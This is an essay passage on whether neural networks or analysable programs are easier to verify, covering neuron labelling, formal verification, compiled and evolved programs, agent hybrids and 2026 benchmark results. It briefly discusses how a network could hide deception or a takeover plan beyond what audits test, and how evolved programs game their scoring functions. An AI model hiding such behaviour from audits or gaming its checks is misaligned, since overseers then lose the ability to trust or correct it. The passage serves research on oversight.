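In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back, word by word, the activity that its description implied. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the audited neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes when it fires strongly, which is also when the descriptions work best.

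These are averages over ordinary text, but a rival would worry about rare behaviour. If a model betrayed its partners once in a million conversations, the activity responsible could be hidden in that 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also grant that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### From labelled parts to a complete account

Critics have questioned both the essay's evidence and its conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. He said this before the companion paper appeared, and the prediction tests partly address his objection. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but thought its definition of a single meaning too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the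 essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. Yudkowsky, whose 1998 argument about neural networks is discussed earlier, responded with a sceptical parable.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. People may understand part of what a neuron does without being sure that they understand all of it. In Nanda's example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, or about 47 billion pairs, and a real plan would probably involve far more than two neurons. Shone and Dunlap's work gives this some support. They found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, although those neurons were generally about related things.

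Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, just as a person might know the main job of nearly every employee in a large company without knowing how it decided to close a factory.

In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, such as deception. The strongest version of his view is that such work might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls "highly speculative".

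The crossword argument is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't answer Nanda's point about guarantees. The answers in a nearly finished crossword confirm each other because every square belongs to a known word, whereas an account of a network can fit everything researchers have tested and still miss a combination they never triggered.

Large symbolic programs have a similar problem, as the example of millions of interacting rules showed. But a program's text limits where interactions can happen. In the payment program, only code that calls `send` can move money, so an analyst can ignore everything else. In a typical network, every neuron in one layer can affect every neuron in the next, and few of the weights are exactly zero. To be certain, an analyst has to show that thousands of tiny influences never add up to something important.

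### Shorter proofs through better understanding

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues measured how much an explanation of a network helps in proving how accurate it is. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all possible inputs. The simplest method of proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already allow 16,777,216 inputs, and each further number multiplies the work by 64.

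Knowing how the networks work makes most of those runs unnecessary. These networks give much more attention to larger numbers, then copy to the output the number they attend to most. The two steps can be checked separately, by measuring how much more attention the network gives one number than another and testing whether it copies each number correctly. Combining the results gives a proven bound that holds for every input.

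Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for a network, and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works. Proofs based on a more faithful understanding guaranteed a minimum closer to the network's true accuracy.

This is a stricter test of an interpretation than whether its label sounds plausible, because a wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee or none. The main obstacle in the same experiments was small irregularities in the weights that weren't part of any method the researchers could identify. In normal use these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and the allowances compound. Gross and colleagues saw this as a key challenge for the approach. The results also quantify Nanda's objection, since the unexplained remainder spoils the guarantee.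 Larger networks have more layers over which the allowances can grow.

### Proving things without understanding the method

Other tools are designed to prove claims about a network without first explaining it. As a simple example, two sums are enough to check all sixteen inputs to the second evenness unit from earlier, which has weights of 1, 1, 1 and −4 and a bias of 1. If the ones digit is 1, the total is at most 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 + 1 = 0, so the unit outputs "odd". If the ones digit is 0, the total is at least 1, so it outputs "even".

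For a larger network, a verifier works out the range of values each unit in the first layer could take, uses those to get ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output. Simple ranges ignore how values depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges treats the two x's as independent and must allow anything from −1 to 1. After several layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

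The verifier then has to split the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Treating a unit as either on or off reduces it to simple arithmetic and tightens the ranges. But 300 such units have up to 2 to the power of 300 on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can ever violate a given requirement is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. One can see why by building a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle lists conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find out whether each variable can be set to true or false so that all the conditions are satisfied.

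Let each input be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the condition above, the network adds x, 1 − y and z to get a sum s, then computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. To discourage values in between, the network also computes a penalty for each input, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of the condition values minus the penalties. With 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output ever reaches 50 would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

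One pass through a network always finishes, and a verifier could in principle work through every on-off pattern, so Rice's theorem does not rule out verification. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, and only in the worst case, since networks are not trained to encode logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues tested their own verifier on 45 collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved that most of these networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

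Verifiers have since become much more powerful. By 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN, which had won the field's annual competition every year since 2021, could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. But Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights. The usual result for an image classifier is also narrow, showing only that the label of a particular picture will stay the same if each pixel changes by less than some tiny amount.

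Researchers prove this sort of property partly because they lack a specification for anything broader. The drone networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so engineers can write down what a dangerous approach is, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers can require that the label stay the same under tiny changes to the image without defining what a cat looks like, but a network that mislabels the cat can also meet that requirement.

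A language model is harder still, because whether it deceives someone depends on its words, the facts, and the information it had when it produced those words. A specification for the payment program can refer to `send` by name, but a network has no part labelled "what the model takes to be true". Reliable descriptions of neurons might eventually supply such labels, and a verifier could then try to prove that certain neurons never fire together. The proof would rule out deception only if the descriptions were right on every input, including inputs chosen by an adversary. Cammarata also expects "deception" to break up into smaller mechanisms that nobody can list without examining the network, so researchers would have to find them all before they could write the requirement.

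## Evolved programs, designed networks and hybrids

Training found the weights of a large language model such as Qwen3-32B, and weights are all that the trained model consists of. People often treat these as a single fact and contrast "designed programs" with "grown networks". But how a system came about and what form it takes are separate matters, and all four combinations exist. Here is the evenness task again, solved in each way:

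| | Someone designed it | A search found it |
|---|---|---|
| **Program text** | `n % 2 == 0` | `(n * n) % 4 == 0` |
| **Weights** | 0, 0, 0 and −2, with a bias of 1 | 0, 1, 0 and −2, with a bias of 1 |

The hand-written test and the trained weights are the same as before. The designed weights come from someone who knows that only the ones digit matters. The total is 1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one.

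A search that tried random formulas and kept any that correctly sorted the numbers 0 to 15 into even and odd might return the formula with `n * n`, without anyone having thought of the idea behind it. A reader can still prove the formula right for every whole number, because the square of an even number is a multiple of 4 and the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The same search might return `n in (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14)`, which also passes all sixteen tests, but a reader can quickly see that it is wrong about 16.

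### An evolved circuit with no neurons

A search that doesn't use a neural network can also produce something very hard to analyse. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that evolved on a real chip. The chip was a grid of logic cells that software can rewire, and Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specify how all 100 cells are set up.

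The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, and even the faster tone's cycle lasts about 20,000 times as long.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by combining and randomly altering the better strings. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly whenever the tone changed.

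Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. Only about half of it had a connected path to the output. A program held cells at constant values one at a time, undoing the change whenever performance suffered. This left 32 working cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant, in the bottom right corner, severely damaged performance even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

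The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made small errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. In a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

The 1,800 bits describe the wiring completely but omit some of the physical effects that made the circuit work. A proof based on the wiring alone would apply to a different machine, one in which the bottom right cell could be ignored. seL4's designers wrote code to fit the hardware model that their proofs assume, whereas Thompson's search selected anything that worked on the chip.

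Thompson explained that human engineers avoid such designs because they can't keep track of every physical interaction at once. Instead, they divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and build up from there. The search could work without these restrictions, and Thompson deliberately didn't impose them.

### A network compiled from a program

Neural networks can also be designed. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces transformer weights from a program written in RASP, a readable language whose operations match those of a transformer (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023).

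One of their programs reads a string of letters and gives, at each letter, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Then it averages the marks up to each position.

Tracr makes a graph of these steps, works out which values each one can produce, and translates each step separately. Marking uses one letter at a time, so it becomes an ordinary layer of units. Averaging combines information from several positions, so it becomes an attention component. Tracr puts these components in the right order and gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that the layers pass along. In this example the list has 14 places, of which twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Finally, Tracr writes out the weights.

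Someone who knows what each place holds can follow the network's computation number by number. Lindner and colleagues point out that training could in principle have found the same weights. If it had, every proof about the compiled network would also apply to the trained one, although its owner might not know how to begin analysing it.

They also made compiled networks harder to read. They trained a matrix to compress the list of numbers into a shorter one while preserving the computation, and left all the other weights unchanged. The compressed networks dropped variables they did not need and stored the less important of the rest in superposition, which gave these designed networks some of the tangle people associate with trained ones.

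Tracr can do little to make a superintelligence analysable, because it needs a readable program to compile, and nobody has written one that can hold a conversation. Its main use is testing interpretability tools on networks whose workings researchers already know.

### Searching for programs

If readable programs are too hard for people to write, a search might find them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs with the help of language models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with some others as further examples. The model proposes edits, each specifying lines to find and their replacements. The scoring function then runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores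 the program in the database with its score.

The evolved programs can be hundreds of lines long. One of them searched for ways to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers and found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Anyone can check the new method with algebra, without knowing how the search found it.

Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolved rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The company liked that engineers could read the rule, debug it and predict what it would do. The AlphaEvolve system also proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, written in the language that chip designers use. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still did the same job. Thompson's circuit also evolved, but engineers could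 verify Google's because its design language describes ordinary digital logic.

Evolved code can still be messy. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical constants, and about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. In runs on mathematical problems, the best program typically had about 70% more constants than the starting one. A constant tuned by search is rather like a neural network's weight, in that a reader can see its value but not the reason for it. A program with enough of these constants would be hard to understand even though its code is readable.

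Some programs also did better on the scoring function than on the actual problem, like the formula that fails at 16. On one programming-contest task, a system improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on hidden tests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints that would steer the search towards valid solutions. So people still do a good deal of design work, much of it on the scoring function.

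Unlike AlphaEvolve, AlexNot uses no neural network. Case and Danger (2026) built it for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of grids, before and after a hidden change, such as deleting everything except the largest shape. The solver must apply the same change to a new grid.

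AlexNot uses evolutionary search to look for a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It favours short programs that leave few errors to correct, because these compress the examples well. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search, and AlexNot keeps a range of candidate programs. People can read these programs, so they can see which rule AlexNot selected and, if the answer is wrong, where the rule fails.

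AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the third-place entry in its 2025 contest scored 12.6% at about $0.20 per puzzle. That entry was scored on a private set, so the results are only roughly comparable. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the contest with 24.0%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard at Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest, which suggests that each solves some puzzles the other misses.

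These scores are far below those of the best language models. The small network in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) is a closer match, with a score of about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its method is in its 75 million trained parameters, so finding out which rule it applied would require interpretability research.

Case and Danger do not want AI to go back to purely symbolic methods, and present AlexNot as a proof of concept. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped them with the code and research. A neural network therefore contributed to AlexNot's development, but this does not make its programs any harder to read.

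### When the network stays in charge

Neural networks now write a lot of code. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a report from early 2026 that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models. Other hybrids add a proof checker. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of AI agents improved programs for quantum computers. According to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*, separate teams of Gemini 4 agents proposed changes, and the proof checker Lean tested whether they were correct. One change cut the computing resources needed for a simulation of nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8. The proofs had to replace testing because no existing machine can run these programs.

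In that project, the networks' job ends when the program and its proof are complete. Users can rely on the result without understanding Gemini, just as the recipient of proof-carrying code need not understand its author. An AI agent is different, because the network goes on making decisions while the system runs. Here is a simple agent that uses the repaired `pay` function from earlier:

```
def handle(request: str) -> None:
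    decision = model(request)
    if decision.approve:
        pay(decision.amount)
```

Suppose `model` is a network with 32 billion weights. A reader can still prove that no single payment will exceed 500 euros, because `pay` enforces the limit whatever the network returns. But a supplier wants to know whether the agent will pay once the goods arrive, and that depends on `decision.approve`, which comes from the network. Adding a million more lines of code around these, all proved correct, would not help the supplier find out, because the network would still choose which of the possible payments to make.

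How much the supplier can learn from the code therefore depends on how much the code leaves to the network. At one extreme is a single line:

```
exec(model(request))
```

In one kind of hybrid, a designed component runs whatever program the network writes. That component is perfectly readable, but it allows anything the computer allows. Agents that write and run their own code work much like this unless something outside them restricts what the code can do. A rival might read every program such an agent had written and still be unable to predict the next one.

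The programmers could instead give the network a smaller job:

```
def settle(order: Order, photo: Image) -> None:
    if shows_delivery(photo):
        pay(order.price)
```

Here `shows_delivery` is a network that takes a photo and outputs yes or no. The supplier can now work out that the agent will pay for an order within the limit exactly when the network recognises a delivery. The supplier may not know how reliably the network does this, but can test it, and that is a much narrower question than whether the agent is honest.

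In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a robot system from Tufts University that divides the work in a similar way. A network recognises patterns, and a symbolic planner works out the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. It also solved a four-block version it had not seen before 78% of the time, while the neural models failed completely. So putting the decisions in readable code can improve performance, at least for a puzzle with a few simple rules, but nobody knows how to write such a planner for a task like negotiating a treaty.

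Drexler is more optimistic about opaque components. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people can control a system whose algorithms they can't read by restricting the information and resources that each component receives. Suppose the payment agent deletes the customer's name from each request before passing it to a network with no memory. A reader can then prove from the code, without looking at the weights, that the network will treat two requests the same if they differ only in the name.

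That guarantee is useful, and it shows that some claims about a system can be proved even when one of its components is opaque. But it is easy to overrate, because the network might still infer who the customer is from an address or a style of writing. Deleting those as well would leave the network with less information to work with. Drexler's approach is to build broad abilities out of many components with narrow jobs. But something has to decide which component does what, and if that is a network free to assign the jobs as it likes, the supplier has the same problem with that network.

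Some current projects are organised this way. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the AI safety company Resolution put a major piece of mathematics into machine-checked form. A researcher and some agents wrote a 112-page plan, then one agent took charge and started others to do the mathematics and write the proofs. They produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week. The proof checker can confirm every line, so the size of the output and the opacity of the managing agent matter little here. Both would matter a great deal if the lines were code for deciding whom to trust, unless someone had also proved something about the code as a whole.

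### Making a search produce analysable systems

Whether someone can analyse a system therefore depends mainly on its form, its size and how its parts interact. How it was made is still a clue. Human designers tend to divide a system into separate parts because they could not finish it otherwise, while a search keeps any system that scores well, even if it has no such divisions.

But people choose what the search may alter and what it rewards. Novikov and colleagues let users add a second score, for which a language model grades each program on qualities such as simplicity. AlexNot's preference for short programs has a similar effect. Even Thompson planned a stricter experiment that would test every circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that no circuit could succeed by relying on one chip's quirks.

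Thompson thought that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would have needed, because the search could exploit anything the chip could do. A developer who limits a search to short programs with separate parts may lose some of that advantage, while competitors who accept any weights that score well do not.

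## Which kind is likelier to reach superintelligence first

So far, developers who accept any weights that score well have built the most capable systems. The leading AI models of December 2026, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are all built on neural networks. There are also three older arguments for expecting the first superintelligence to be a network. First, general methods that use a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. Second, people have many skills that they cannot write down as rules. Third, evolution produced human intelligence without a designer.

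Neural networks' lead is partly due to funding. Companies have spent far more on them than on any alternative, and nobody knows what a symbolic approach would achieve with the same budget. But symbolic AI had decades of funding first, and most of the money moved to networks only after they had begun to outperform it.

### Why computing power favours networks

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument for general methods. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if computing power will stay the same, so they improve their systems by adding what they know about the problem. Soon after a typical project ends,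 much more computing power is available, and a simpler method that can use it does better.

In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, although it scored them with a formula that people had written and tuned. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, added a small trained network to score positions, and they later deleted the handwritten formula. Stockfish still uses ordinary, readable code to list the legal moves and search through them.

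Sutton's lesson from chess counts against knowledge that people put in by hand, like the facts typed into Cyc, and so against a superintelligence that programmers write themselves. It doesn't rule out a symbolic program that a search finds, though people often draw a broader conclusion from chess. The methods that keep winning are search and learning, as the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in notes on Sutton's essay, and a search can work on program text as well as on weights. AlphaEvolve and AlexNot both search for programs.

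Weights are easier to search than program text, because training can calculate which way to shift each weight, and program text allows no such calculation. Suppose a search for the right divisor in the evenness test starts from `n % 5 == 0` and can change the divisor by 1 at a time. On the numbers from 0 to 15, a divisor of 5 gives 8 right answers, a divisor of 4 gives 12, and a divisor of 3 gives 8. A search that accepts only improvements will therefore stop at 4 and never reach the correct divisor, 2.

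Practical searches can escape such traps through methods such as AlexNot's range of candidates and AlphaEvolve's larger edits. But AlphaEvolve's edits come from a neural network, which someone had to train first.

### Skills without rules, and evolution

Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but nobody can give a stranger rules for doing it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. In a passage quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, Sutton similarly argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

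Programs may still be able to do these things. A trained face-recognition network, together with the code that runs it, is already a program that recognises faces. It is less clear whether a short program could do the same. If the skill depends on millions of small regularities, a symbolic version would need something like millions of rules, and would be hard to analyse for much the same reason as the network. If people unknowingly use a shorter method, a search might find it, as training found the dial method for addition. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for programmers, but much less so for a search that writes programs.

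Evolution produced human brains without anyone understanding intelligence, which seems to show that a search can produce a whole mind. Engineers can run searches too, and unlike evolution they can select directly for intelligence, so perhaps they can also succeed without understanding it.

One weakness in this argument is a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on almost no others. Human existence shows that such a search can succeed, but is weak evidence of how much searching it usually takes.

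Evolution also had only living cells to build with, so the fact that brains use neurons doesn't show that neurons are the best material. Birds, similarly, don't show that aircraft should have feathers. Thompson's circuit also evolved, but it contained no neurons.

Even in people, evolution did not set the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or over 16,000 for every bit, so genes must mostly specify how a brain grows and learns. In this respect the genome is more like Karpathy's 200 lines of Python than a file of weights. Someone might understand the whole genome and still know little about what a particular person believes.

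Evolution is good evidence that intelligence can arise without a designer, but weak evidence about whether neural networks or analysable programs will work better. This evidence mattered more in 1998, when Charpentier used it, because artificial neural networks could do so little then. The performance of these networks is now better evidence than the comparison with brains.

### Critics who want a different network

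Many critics of today's AI think large language models will fall short, but they often expect another kind of neural network to reach superintelligence first. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises an interview in which Sutton, one of these critics, called language models a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. He wants an agent that learns continually from its own experience, with no separate training phase. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that learning by imitating people and learning from rewards are complementary.

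If Sutton is right, a rival would probably find superintelligence harder to inspect. An agent that learned continually would still be a grown system, and its weights would keep changing after the rival had inspected them.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised an objection about data on 22 November 2026. He was replying to Elon Musk, who had taken the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence had arrived (NDTV, 2026). LeCun said that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while AI developers have billions of hours of driving data and still have no car that can drive itself under all conditions. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

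One person answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is about 100,000 waking hours, still at least 10,000 times less than LeCun's figure for the machines, so the machines do learn less efficiently. Another pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. A system that learns slowly can still become very good where data is plentiful, or where it can generate its own by practising, as in games and mathematics.

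Driving is also a poor test of superintelligence, which concerns intellectual fields. LeCun's objection is stronger in fields where experience is scarce, such as managing a kind of crisis that has happened only twice. But it does not support symbolic programs. LeCun has long proposed networks that learn to predict how the world will change, and a rival would find their weights no easier to read.

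### Critics who want symbols

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument for symbols in 1988. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic system explains this easily, because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule. A network might learn to handle one and not the other, depending on its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic if its units carried out symbolic operations, but then the symbols would explain its thinking, with the network serving only as hardware.

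Experiments later found the weakness they had described. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The networks also learned "jump" on its own, but almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 the same researchers trained a transformer on a long series of small invented tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. This training taught it to combine new words about as systematically as people do, without an added symbolic component.

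François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, raised a similar objection. In a 2024 podcast he called large language models a dead end on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person. He said OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years because language models were absorbing the money that other ideas needed. Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it predates all the results below. Chollet favours a hybrid of deep learning (training many-layered networks) and program synthesis (automatically searching for programs).

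Chollet designed ARC-AGI-2 to test whether a system can combine concepts it has learned in new ways. In 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0% and OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that by November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% at $0.50 per puzzle.

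Chollet had already softened his view a little. In January 2025 he wrote that a system that passes the first and simplest ARC test has some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, though perhaps far less than a person. The later scores go well beyond what he conceded. Chollet built ARC to show that networks cannot combine concepts in new ways, but its results no longer support that claim.

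### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that people were still promoting neural networks as a bold new idea, even though the networks had failed for 30 years to produce real AI. He added that this failure did not prove anything. He also thought that traditional symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon.

In the same post he wrote that a neural network was more analysable than the usual symbolic system, because more of its thinking happened on a chip where he could look at it. A symbolic system depended more on what its programmers had in mind when they typed in the facts. The networks he described usually had three layers. In a 2023 public talk, he called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" and guessed that something smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as important as the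 transformer. By then he had changed his mind about how soon networks would become powerful, and the networks had become much harder to read.

Even in 2025, many experts doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March of that year. Of those who answered, 76% thought this outcome unlikely or very unlikely.

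The results of 2026 are evidence against this majority's view, but they don't settle the matter, because developers did more than scale up their models. They also improved the training methods and gave models tools and better ways to keep track of long tasks. A respondent could fairly say that these were the missing new ideas. But all of them were additions to grown networks, so the survey was a poor guide to whether another architecture would soon take over.

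Forecasts about mathematics were also too cautious. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. In October 2026, the month before the proof appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, made a better forecast in 2024, when he predicted that methods which rely on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields. So far this looks right, and it affects what one can infer from the proof.

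### What networks did in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an AI into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring heavily penalises wasted actions. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

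The early failures looked like those the critics had predicted. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by two models. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for Breakout, an old arcade game.

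In July OpenAI reported a much higher score by changing the setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, this model's reasoning disappeared after each action. OpenAI's setup kept it, and summarised older material when there was too much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both kinds of setup in September:

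| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | | The Decoder |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | thezvi |

Chollet considers general-purpose settings of this kind fair if nobody developed them for the test and every customer can use them. Still, the gap between the columns shows that a network's ability depends partly on the software around it, since the same network does much worse when it loses its earlier reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

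How GPT-6 Astra played is as relevant to the dispute about symbols as its score. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for recording the game's state and planning moves. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is.

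Marcus, Fodor and Pylyshyn deserve some credit, since a network that became good at unfamiliar problems did so partly by using symbols. But the network wrote these symbols itself, in a notation that no programmer had designed. Such a network is very different from a symbolic superintelligence, because its weights still determined which notes it made and whether it acted on them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, also combined the two approaches. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines for the proof checker Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*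 quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he guided the work to a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thinks that current AI could not have done this alone. He stresses the role of Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, and compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers built Deep Blue only for chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and holds conversations. But Marcus is right that Lean mattered. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as an older, literal style of computation. A grown network did much of the work of finding the result, which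 readable code then certified.

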